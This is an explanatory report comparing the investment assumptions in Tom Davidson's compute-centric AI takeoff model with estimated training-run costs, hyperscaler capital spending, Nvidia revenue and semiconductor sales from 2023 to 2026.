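# Tom Davidson's takeoff model and AI spending: what it assumed and what was spent, 2023–2025

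## What does the model assume about money going into AI?

Forecasters use "AI takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to being able to do nearly all of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a report estimating how long that period will last. He called the report a draft in the post announcing it, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Scott Alexander's 2023 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten says the report came out that January, so most of its data come from 2022 or earlier.

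*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the summary published by Open Philanthropy, gives the model's main forecasts. Across 10,000 simulations, the median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043. One simulation in ten reaches that point before 2030, and one in five does not reach it until after 2070. The median time to go from 20% of those tasks to all of them is about three years. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could finish them within a year. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020.

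These forecasts come from an economic simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced the institute's website for the model, where anyone can change the inputs.

### How money enters the model

AI capability in the model depends on a single number, the effective compute in the largest training run. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI system, and its size is a count of FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Effective compute adjusts that count for the quality of the algorithms, so that one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson breaks the number down like this:

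effective compute in the largest run = algorithm efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

dollars spent on the run = world spending on compute × global compute share

The global compute share is the fraction of the world's computing capacity that goes into the largest training run. At each time step, the model multiplies these factors and uses the result to calculate what fraction of cognitive tasks AI can perform. Automating those tasks raises economic output and speeds up research, which enlarges the next step's training run. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10^32 effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 is enough for all of them. The largest run he knew of in mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10^24.

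Money affects all three factors in the first line. It buys computation, pays for the hardware research that raises FLOP per dollar, and pays for the software research that makes algorithms more efficient. The model therefore needs a growth rate for each kind of spending.

In the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says he thinks of world spending on compute as something like the number of chips in the world, and of FLOP per dollar as the computation each chip can do. He expected production to be the bottleneck once demand took off, and he left out the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause. If buyers paid twice as much for the same number of chips, company accounts would show spending doubling, but spending in the model would not grow.

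### Wake-up

Davidson thought AI systems well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. When he wrote, investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions. He expected the gap to start closing once governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies recognised AI's potential value, a moment he called "wake-up". In the model, spending follows its recent trends until wake-up, then grows about as fast as Davidson thought physically and organisationally possible.

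The simulation needs a definite trigger for wake-up. The best guess in the summary is the point when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, or about $3 trillion of work a year on Davidson's figures for world wages, though a footnote in the same summary still gives 3%. The trigger depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Davidson did not model firms' incentives to invest, and he called his treatment of investment before and after wake-up "hacky assumptions".

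Alexander reports that the model put wake-up around 2034, a date he already thought "way too conservative" when he wrote his review. He also thought that wake-up would happen gradually and that the model used a single date for convenience.

### The growth rates

Davidson states growth as instantaneous rates, where a rate g multiplies a quantity by e^g each year. This is close to an ordinary annual percentage when rates are small, but a rate of 97% means growth of about 2.6 times a year rather than 1.97 times. Instantaneous rates are convenient because they add when quantities are multiplied. Growth of 22% in world spending on compute and 75% in the global compute share therefore gives 97% growth in dollars spent on the largest run.

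| Quantity | Rate before wake-up | Rate after wake-up | Yearly multiple after wake-up | Davidson would be surprised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | recent trend | 22% | 1.25 | under 10% or over 40% |
| Global compute share | recent trend, then flat from 2030 | about 75% | 2.1 | no bounds given for this figure |
| Dollars on the largest run, while the share is rising | follows from the two rows above | 97% | 2.6 | |
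| Dollars on the largest run, once the share reaches its cap | | 22% | 1.25 | |
| Hardware research spending | 4–5% | 17% | 1.19 | under 8% or over 35% |
| Software research spending | about 20% | 25% | 1.28 | under 15% or over 40% |

Davidson called the numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and said that one significant figure would be more appropriate than the two he printed.

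Spending growth speeds up unevenly at wake-up. Spending on hardware research, which had been growing very slowly, starts to rise steadily, while growth in software research spending and world spending on compute barely changes. In Davidson's rough projection, spending on discrete graphics processors, the kind of chip that trains AI, grows about fivefold before 2030, or around 20% a year from 2022. Most of the jump in training budgets comes from a single developer taking a much larger share of the world's chips, which continue to be made at a brisk pace.

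### Where the 22% comes from

Davidson had no direct evidence of how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried as hard as it could, so he collected growth rates from situations that were similar in some respect.

The semiconductor industry's revenue grew 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2020. Davidson gave this little weight because weak demand had held the industry back for much of that time. He considered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the most advanced chips, a better guide, since a single firm can take customers from its rivals and so is less limited by demand. TSMC's revenue grew 14% a year over the decade to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. Its capital spending was on course to grow 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggested that output was expanding, on top of any price rises. But its workforce had grown only 8% a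 year, and Davidson doubted that output could grow that much faster than the workforce for long.

Davidson looked at wartime munitions as an example of an industry facing almost unlimited demand. In the Second World War, output in the countries he examined mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year, with the United States as high as 80% from a low base. Much of that growth came from refitting existing factories, which would not help with leading-edge chips. He also considered estimates of how long it takes to build a chip factory, which ranged from two to five years. If each existing factory could help create one more in that time, which he thought was an aggressive assumption, the number of factories would grow by 14% to 35% a year.

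From the last three comparisons, Davidson drew rough annual growth ranges of 15–30% (TSMC), 20–30% (munitions) and 10–25% (factories). The average of their midpoints is 22%, a doubling about every three years. He set aside a figure of about 30% for the AI chip market because he thought the growth probably came from AI chips displacing other chips on existing production lines.

That last choice matters for any comparison with real spending, because displacement can let AI spending grow much faster than the industry's capacity for years while AI chips are a small part of its output. The 22% describes how fast factories and supply chains can expand, so it is a poor guide to how fast buyers can redirect existing output or bid up its price.

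### How large a share one training run can take

Davidson estimated growth in the global compute share from the computation used in the largest training runs, which rose about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, an instantaneous rate of 210% a year. He subtracted 30 percentage points each for cheaper computation and growth in world spending, which left the share growing at about 150% a year. He expected slower growth after that, because training across more chips in parallel raises hard engineering problems and factories would have to switch from other chips to AI chips.

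His guess in that passage is a tenfold rise roughly every two years, or 110%. He could imagine it being as low as 55% or as high as 450%, which is a hundredfold rise in about a year. The totals at the end of the discussion use 75% without explaining the change, and the 97% depends on that lower figure. The summary mixes up the two rates. It gives growth of "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but tripling every year is a rate of 110%, and 72% is only a doubling. One of its footnotes allows three years for each tenfold rise, which is 77%. The tripling looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. With 110% for the share, dollars on the largest run would grow by a factor of 3.7 a year after wake-up instead of 2.6.

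The share cannot grow for long at either speed. Davidson set a realistic maximum of 10% of the world's yearly computation for one run, which a developer could reach by using 30% of all capacity for four months. To see how far off that limit was, he commissioned an estimate of the world's computing capacity from Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. Lohn's figures came to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year from discrete graphics processors alone, and ten times that including the processors in phones and other devices. Davidson warned that the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

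This left room for the share to grow between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold from that of the largest training run of 2022. Davidson expected training budgets to grow faster than the world's stock of chips even before wake-up, so that by 2030 the share could grow only another tenfold to a hundredfold. The model holds the share constant from 2030 until wake-up.

At 75% a year, the largest run's share of world spending would reach its limit, a tenfold increase, in about three years. World spending would roughly double in that time, so dollars on the largest run would grow roughly twentyfold. After that, training budgets can rise only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

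Davidson drew the odd conclusion from this that if developers scale up their training runs early, while AI is still weak, they will have no room left for a sudden increase once AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, the point from which he measured takeoff. He did not recommend scaling up early, since a rush of investment might itself trigger wake-up and shorten the time for safety work.

### The ceilings on spending

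Davidson also capped world spending on compute, assuming it would grow until it reached 10% of gross world product (the total output of the world economy), or about $10 trillion a year. He reasoned that about 60% of output goes to human wages, and that if chips did the work of brains, spending on them might be comparable. He then cut the figure heavily to allow for the other costs of running AI and the chance that AI labour would be cheap. Because one training run can take at most 10% of world compute, spending on a run is capped at 1% of gross world product, the figure also given in the summary. In most simulations, full automation arrives before spending gets that high.

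Parts of the full text are out of date. Immediately after giving the 10% ceiling on world spending, Davidson asks "Why 30%?", evidently the previous value. A footnote still uses 30% to calculate the limit for a single run, getting 3% of gross world product. The full text's ceiling on hardware research is also out of date. It is 3% of gross world product, based on an argument that starts from chip revenues of $30 trillion, whereas the summary gives 1%. None of these limits could have affected spending in 2023–2025, because actual spending was far below them.

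The summary is also inconsistent about what the 22% measures. In one place it is the growth of dollar spending, and in another it is the growth of the fraction of world output that goes to compute, with economic growth added on top. The model's economy grows at about 3% a year before AI has much effect, so if dollar spending grows at 22%, the fraction grows at about 19%. A reader who took 22% as the growth of the fraction would calculate that dollar spending grows at 25%.

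The published results also differ. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff, while the summary reports 2043 and 2.9 years. The code, which Epoch published as *Full Takeoff Model*, reads its inputs from a separate spreadsheet, so someone could change the settings without revising the text.

### Spending on research

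To estimate growth in hardware research spending, Davidson again looked for cases of fast expansion. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from almost nothing. Between 2016 and 2021, the research budgets of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them, grew 19% and 17% a year, while TSMC's grew only 4–5%. He assumed 17% annual growth, starting from about $70–80 billion a year for the whole semiconductor industry. He thought the incentive would be strong, because a developer about to spend $1 trillion on computation would gladly pay $500 billion to double the computation each dollar buys.

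Davidson's fit to past data implied that each doubling of cumulative research spending had led to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Because the cumulative total includes decades of past spending, it responds slowly to larger budgets. When annual budgets begin to grow at 17%, the total at first keeps growing at about 5%, and its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. More money for chip research therefore has little effect on the model's hardware progress within the first few years.

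In the model, research budgets start growing faster at wake-up but never jump. Davidson worried that this was too cautious, because he thought it plausible that budgets would more than double in a one-off increase. He was less sure that the field could use that much money well at once.

Davidson had less evidence on software research. Tamay Besiroglu, an economist of AI, had counted the people publishing machine-learning papers and weighted them by salary. After correcting for inflation, Davidson got annual growth of 20% in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs from 2012 to 2020. He doubted the higher numbers and chose 25% for the period after wake-up. In the model, each doubling of cumulative spending gives about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so algorithms would improve at about 31% a year. He put the starting level of spending at $10–100 billion a year in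 one passage and $10–20 billion in another.

### How much the investment guesses matter

To find out which inputs drive takeoff speed, Davidson and Epoch moved each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value and held the rest fixed. These are the seven he judged most important, in order:

1. the effective compute needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the gap between that amount and the amount needed for 20% of tasks
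3. how much progress suffers when more researchers work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how far the tasks AI cannot yet do hold up research
7. how far extra thinking time can stand in for a larger training run

Growth in investment is not on the list, and its effect on the date of full automation also looks modest. Davidson compared his results with Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, and attributed about two years of the difference to faster growth in training budgets and about six to AI speeding up its own development. The compute requirement matters much more. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

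There are still reasons to think investment matters. The test changed one parameter at a time, but Davidson expected different kinds of AI spending to speed up together, and his main simulations tie them closely to each other. Several growth rates that each make little difference alone could matter more in combination. Rising spending also accounts for much of the early growth in effective compute. Leaving out any help from AI itself, Davidson had effective compute in the largest run growing about fivefold a year just after wake-up, and on a logarithmic scale the 97% growth in dollars accounts for about three-fifths of that. Most simulations in which takeoff lasts less than a year combine a small gap between partial and full automation with plenty of room to raise the global compute share, so a developer can cross most of the gap just by buying more existing chips.

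## Did the largest training runs cost more than the model expected?

*Takeoff speeds report* puts the cost of training PaLM at about $10 million in a footnote, and Davidson's median guess for the most expensive run of 2030 at about $4 billion. That is a 400-fold rise in eight years, or 2.1 times a year. Davidson did not give a training budget for each year, but with steady growth between those two figures, the most expensive run would cost about $21 million in 2023, $45 million in 2024, $95 million in 2025 and $200 million in 2026.

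The model assumed that training spending would grow more slowly than it had in the recent past. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put growth over the previous decade at a factor of about 3.2 a year (half an order of magnitude). For the years in which AI goes from partial to full automation, they put it at a factor of two a year (0.3 of an order of magnitude).

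According to the footnote, Davidson also believed that AI companies could get computation for about a third of what a cloud customer would pay, so the 2030 run might cost its developer about $1 billion. The $4 billion is therefore a rental price and is most comparable to the rental price of real runs.

### What the record runs cost

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a training run. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, which works out how many chips a developer used and for how long, then either multiplies those chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly rate or uses amortisation. Amortisation starts from the hardware's purchase price and counts only the value the chips lost during the run, plus electricity. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues assumed that hardware progress reduces the value of existing chips by about 28% a year,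 so a three-month run is charged about 8% of its cluster's value.

On this basis they estimated $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, the two most expensive publicly announced runs at the time. Using rental prices instead roughly doubled the estimates on average, which would put GPT-4 near $80 million. These estimates exclude staff pay, which, including shares, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing the four models they studied in detail. Davidson's figure also excludes pay, since it covers only computation.

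Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time) for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middles of those ranges give a cost of about $400 million. The estimate is loose, since the low ends give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, and both pricing methods put the cost at $490 million. The agreement is some evidence that the prices are right, but not that the chip-hours are, because Epoch inferred those from vague public statements by xAI.

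| Run | Released | Davidson's path for that year | Estimated cost | Multiple of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $21 million | $40 million amortised, about $80 million rented | 1.9 or about 4 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $21 million | $30 million amortised | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | $95 million | about $400 million rented | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $95 million | $490 million by either method | 5 |

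Every run in the table cost more than the path's figure. GPT-4.5 cost four times that figure, or nine times if it counts towards 2024, when the run took place.

Rental prices are the better match for Davidson's numbers, and they suggest that most of the overshoot came from a single jump between PaLM and GPT-4. At those prices, spending was already about four times the model's path in 2023. It then grew about sixfold from GPT-4 to Grok 4 in a little over two years, or 2.2 times a year, which is hardly faster than Davidson's rate. Using the amortised figure for GPT-4 makes the early gap smaller and the later growth faster, at nearly three times a year.

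Davidson's threefold discount for companies that own their chips would widen the gap. It would lower the path to about $7 million in 2023 and $32 million in 2025, against amortised costs of $40 million and $490 million. But the discount looks too large. Cottier and colleagues found a twofold difference between renting and owning, and the Grok 4 estimate shows no difference.

The model's path doesn't reach $490 million until 2027, so Grok 4 came about two years early. The gap has narrowed since then. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates to July 2026 and shows the record up roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That puts the most expensive known run at about twice the path's $200 million for 2026. The estimates cover only some models, though, so a more expensive run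 could easily be missing.

### How fast the cost per run grew

Growth rates fitted to many models are higher than those calculated from the few record runs. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. From 2016, amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and rental cost grew by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that costs for the largest models double every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 3.5.

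All of these growth rates are higher than Davidson's 2.1, and 3.5 is also higher than the 2.6 he assumed after wake-up. But 3.5 is hard to reconcile with the latest records. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would have led to a run costing about $1.7 billion by July 2026, and no published estimate is close to that.

Cottier and colleagues expected a training run to cost $1 billion by the start of 2027 on their slower trend, whereas Davidson's path reaches that cost in 2028. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The central estimate for GPT-4.5 is less than half that amount.

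### The price of the whole cluster

Estimates are much larger when they include everything a developer must buy before training can begin. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated the hardware cost of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, at $7 billion in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips.

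Davidson's figure covers the computation for one run, while a cluster trains other models and serves users for years. It is therefore misleading to compare the path's $95 million for 2025 with the cluster's $7 billion price, which is more than seventy times as much. xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, and the run's estimated cost is about a fourteenth of the cluster's price. The $7 billion is a better guide to how much capital a company must risk to compete at all.

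The growth of cluster prices is a better test of the model. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019. Cottier and colleagues found a factor of 2.5 a year for the cost of the hardware used to train frontier models. Davidson's figure of 2.1 lies between the two.

Longer training runs explain part of the difference between cluster costs and run costs. Cottier and colleagues split their annual growth factor of 2.4 for run costs into roughly 2.0 for hardware and 1.2 for training time. Davidson's rate was about right for the size of the cluster, but developers were also spending longer training a single model on it.

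If the trend continues, Pilz and colleagues project that the hardware of a leading cluster will cost $200 billion in June 2030. At the ratios of run cost to hardware cost for Colossus and GPT-4, one training run on it would cost $10–14 billion, around three times Davidson's guess for that year.

### Where the rest of OpenAI's compute went

The global compute share depends partly on how developers divide their budgets. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, nearly all of it rented, according to Epoch AI's reconstruction from press reports. About $3 billion went on training, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The research figure depends on Epoch's guess that OpenAI spread the cost over two years in its accounts.

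GPT-4.5's final run used about 6% of the $7 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for all of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of its research and training compute spending. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

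The pattern is similar at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of spending on research and training compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The final runs' share of the computation performed would be somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose in 2025 from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, but Epoch AI concluded that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's total computing power grew that year from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million, with about half of its compute going to users.

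Anthropic's budget has grown even faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

A company's compute spending is therefore a poor estimate of what its largest run cost. Comparing OpenAI's $7 billion with the path's $45 million for 2024 would suggest that Davidson was off by a factor of more than 150, while the cost of the run itself suggests a factor of nine.

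### One run's share of the world's compute

OpenAI has only a small part of the world's AI chips, so 6% of its compute is a much smaller share of the global total. United Nations University puts world AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If that figure describes the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s a year earlier. OpenAI had about 7% of that capacity, so 6% of its compute was a little under 0.5% of the world's. On the same assumptions, Grok 4 used roughly 0.3% of the computation that the world's AI chips could have delivered in 2025.

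Both figures would be lower on Davidson's definition, which also counts processors not used for AI. On either definition, one run uses far less than the model's 10% cap.

The largest runs' share of the world's AI compute also seems to have grown more slowly than Davidson expected. He expected training budgets to rise 400-fold and world computing capacity to rise fivefold by 2030, so the share would grow 80-fold, or 1.7 times a year. Epoch puts growth in frontier training compute at 5 times a year. Dividing that by 3.3, the yearly growth in the world's stock of AI compute, gives 1.5 times a year for the share. Developers spent more on their largest runs than Davidson expected, but the stock grew so quickly that those runs did not take up as much of it.

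This leaves room for the kind of sudden increase behind Davidson's fastest takeoffs. OpenAI could have spent about 60% of its 2024 compute budget on a run costing ten times as much as GPT-4.5. It wouldn't have needed to buy more chips, but it would have had to give up most of its experiments or stop serving users.

The small share of compute that goes to final runs also makes the measure of capability in Davidson's model harder to apply. When a smaller run produces a better AI system, as with GPT-5, the gain can appear only as an improvement in algorithms. The experiments behind GPT-5 were expensive, but that money falls under software research in Davidson's model, not under training budgets. Some algorithmic progress that looks surprisingly fast may therefore be the result of higher spending on experiments than expected.

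### Two retrospectives

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer measurements into Davidson's model. Crox found effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in the original settings of the interactive version. The faster growth alone moved the model's central forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox's final date of around 2030 depended on a second change, which was not based on spending data. Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and so lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

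Scott Alexander used Crox's work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), which covers both Davidson's model and Cotra's Bio Anchors. Alexander gives Epoch's numbers too much credit by attributing the whole move to 2030 to them. He thought Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation. Their big mistake was putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%.

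According to Alexander, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times. Epoch measured growth of 3.6 times a year in physical compute, and better algorithms multiplied that by 3.0. Without algorithms, the forecast was for physical compute to grow about 2.8 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, and spending, chip prices and longer runs account for the rest.

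Alexander's "pretty close" can be true even if training runs cost four or five times the model's path, because he compared growth rates, which do not reflect an early jump in the level of spending. He also counted the length of training runs separately from willingness to spend. For hardware alone, Cottier and colleagues' growth rate of 2.0 times a year is almost the same as Davidson's 2.1.

Alexander's 3.6 and Crox's 2.5 are both supposed to describe what the model expected. Crox's figure comes from the interactive version's settings before wake-up. In those settings, compute's fraction of world output grows at 19%, the largest run's share of compute at 55% and the economy at 3%. Algorithms add roughly another 25%. If these are treated as ordinary annual percentages, they compound to a factor of about 2.4, and slow progress in hardware raises it to 2.5.

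The 3.6 probably reflects the trends in Davidson's written report, which are 2.1 for spending and about 1.3 each for cheaper computation and better algorithms. So most of the disagreement is about how quickly chips improve. Davidson meant his percentages as instantaneous rates, so under the interactive settings, spending on the largest run grows by a factor of 2.15 a year. That is almost exactly the rate needed to go from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030.

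## Did spending on chips and data centres outgrow the model?

The largest training runs cost several times what Davidson's path implied, but used only a small fraction of the world's AI chips. Most spending went into a much broader build-up of chips and data centres. Spending on AI chips rose far faster than Davidson extrapolated, while sales of all semiconductors rose more slowly than his 22% a year.

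### Capital expenditure at four companies

Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table leaves out Oracle, the smallest spender of the five. The figures for 2022–2025 come from the companies' financial reports, by calendar year, and include finance leases for Microsoft and Meta. The last column gives the companies' forecasts, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected in October.

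| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 131 | about 220 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total (rounded) | 155 | 154 | 250 | 412 | 720–740 |

Spending was flat in 2023, as Amazon cut back on warehouses and Meta trimmed its budget. It then grew by about 64% a year for two years. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $210 billion in the third quarter. If they meet their forecasts, their spending for the full year will be about 77% higher than in 2025.

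The companies' total spending grew at an instantaneous rate of 33% a year from 2022 to 2025, and the rate for 2026 would be about 57%. Davidson said he would be surprised if world spending on compute grew at a rate above 40%. These totals only loosely match world spending on compute, because they include land, buildings, power equipment and, for Amazon, delivery vans, and they cover only the companies that expanded most.

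None of the four says exactly how much it spends on AI. Alphabet comes closest. It said that the vast majority of its $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 went on technical infrastructure to support AI, with about 65% of the infrastructure money buying servers and networking equipment and the rest data centres. At Amazon, the cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of $78.7 billion. (That is 65%, although Fitzgerald gives 73%.)

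If spending on everything except AI stayed at the 2022 total, AI would account for about $257 billion in 2025, or 62% of spending, and close to 80% in 2026. This estimate is crude. It could be too low, because some of the 2022 money already went on AI, or too high, because ordinary cloud computing has kept growing since.

These sums are still a small share of the world economy. The International Monetary Fund put world output at roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so the four companies' total capital spending was 0.35% of it, up from 0.15% in 2022. The AI part was about 0.2%, on the crude estimate. The 2026 forecasts amount to just under 0.6%, far below Davidson's ceiling of 10% for world spending on compute.

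The companies' own cash is a nearer limit than that ceiling. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page includes a June projection that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in that quarter. Further growth at the recent pace would have to rely on borrowing and outside investors.

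### Stargate and other promises

The best-known figure of the period, $500 billion, was planned spending. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a venture that intended to invest that amount in American AI data centres over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for the financing and OpenAI for operations. Spread evenly, the planned investment is $125 billion a year, a little less than Amazon's entire capital spending in 2025.

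In September 2025 OpenAI said its chosen sites would provide nearly 7 of the planned 10 gigawatts and cost more than $400 billion over three years. Investors had committed much less by the end of the year. Crusoe, the company building the first campus in Abilene, Texas, had raised about $15 billion with its partners, and banks were arranging about $38 billion in loans for further sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Builders draw such loans as work proceeds, so most of this money was still unspent.

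Even less was running, just two of the eight buildings at Abilene, a campus designed for 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon data centre used by Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, cost $35 billion, including chips. At that rate, a quarter of Abilene would cost around $10 billion, or 2% of the headline figure.

In November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, as the world's largest data centre, ahead of any Stargate site. When Epoch AI launched its chip database, it calculated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that all the AI chips it tracked would draw just over 10 gigawatts, or about twice that with the equipment around them. If the partners completed the full Stargate plan, its 10 gigawatts would equal roughly half of that larger figure.

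Other commitments are larger than Stargate. Alphabet ended September 2026 with $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four years of spending at its 2026 rate, plus $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations. Some spending also never appears in the capital expenditure of the company that will use the building. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Adding commitments like these to capital expenditure would count much of the same money twice, once when a company signs and again when it pays.

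### AI chips

Chip sales are a better test, since the model's spending is on computation. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the AI chip market at "probably" $20 billion a year and mentions an extrapolation in which it grows 15-fold by 2030. If the starting figure is for 2022, the market would grow 40% a year, reaching $55 billion in 2025 and $300 billion in 2030.

Nvidia's accounts allow a comparison with one seller. Its financial years end in late January, so the year to January 2026 is close to calendar 2025. Its data-centre revenue includes networking equipment, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales estimates separates out "compute", which is mostly AI chips, with some server parts and a little software.

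| $ billion | Davidson's extrapolation, all AI chips | Nvidia data-centre revenue | Nvidia compute revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| 2023 | 28 | 47.5 | 38.9 |
| 2024 | 39 | 115.3 | 102.3 |
| 2025 | 55 | 193.7 | about 164 |

The full-year total for 2025 comes from Nvidia (2026). The 2025 compute figure is an estimate, based on the assumption that compute made up 84% of data-centre revenue in the last quarter, as it did in the first three.

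Nvidia alone therefore sold about three times as much in 2025 as Davidson's extrapolation gave for the entire market. The true gap is wider, because Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also supply AI chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* attributes just over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia. Its share of spending is probably higher, since Google and Amazon design their own chips and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin.

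Growth has since sped up. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. That is $430 billion a year, including about $360 billion for compute if compute's share has held. The extrapolation does not reach $300 billion until 2030. About $60 billion of the quarter's revenue came from hyperscalers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nearly all the rest came from smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, whose spending almost tripled in a year. The four companies' capital expenditure therefore leaves out a large and fast-growing part of the demand.

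For the model, Davidson used his slower projection for discrete graphics processors, a fivefold rise by 2030, instead of the 15-fold figure. Although that category includes gaming chips, whose sales have grown slowly, the forecast was far too low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 13-fold in three years.

### All semiconductors

The 22% came from evidence about how fast factories can expand, so the fairest comparison is with the whole chip industry and with TSMC, which makes the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. The world sales figures here are from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, and the other figures are from TSMC's reports.

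| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Instantaneous growth, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World semiconductor sales | 574 | 527 | 631 | 792 | 11% a year |
| TSMC revenue | 76 | 69 | 90 | 122 | 16% a year |
| TSMC capital expenditure | 36 | 30 | 30 | 41 | 4% a year |

If world chip sales had grown at Davidson's rate of 22% a year, they would have passed $1.1 trillion in 2025. Actual sales were nearly 30% lower. Starting from 2022 exaggerates the shortfall, because that year came at the end of a boom, and demand for phones, computers and memory then slumped. From 2024 to 2025, chip sales grew 23%, close to Davidson's rate, and TSMC's revenue grew 31%.

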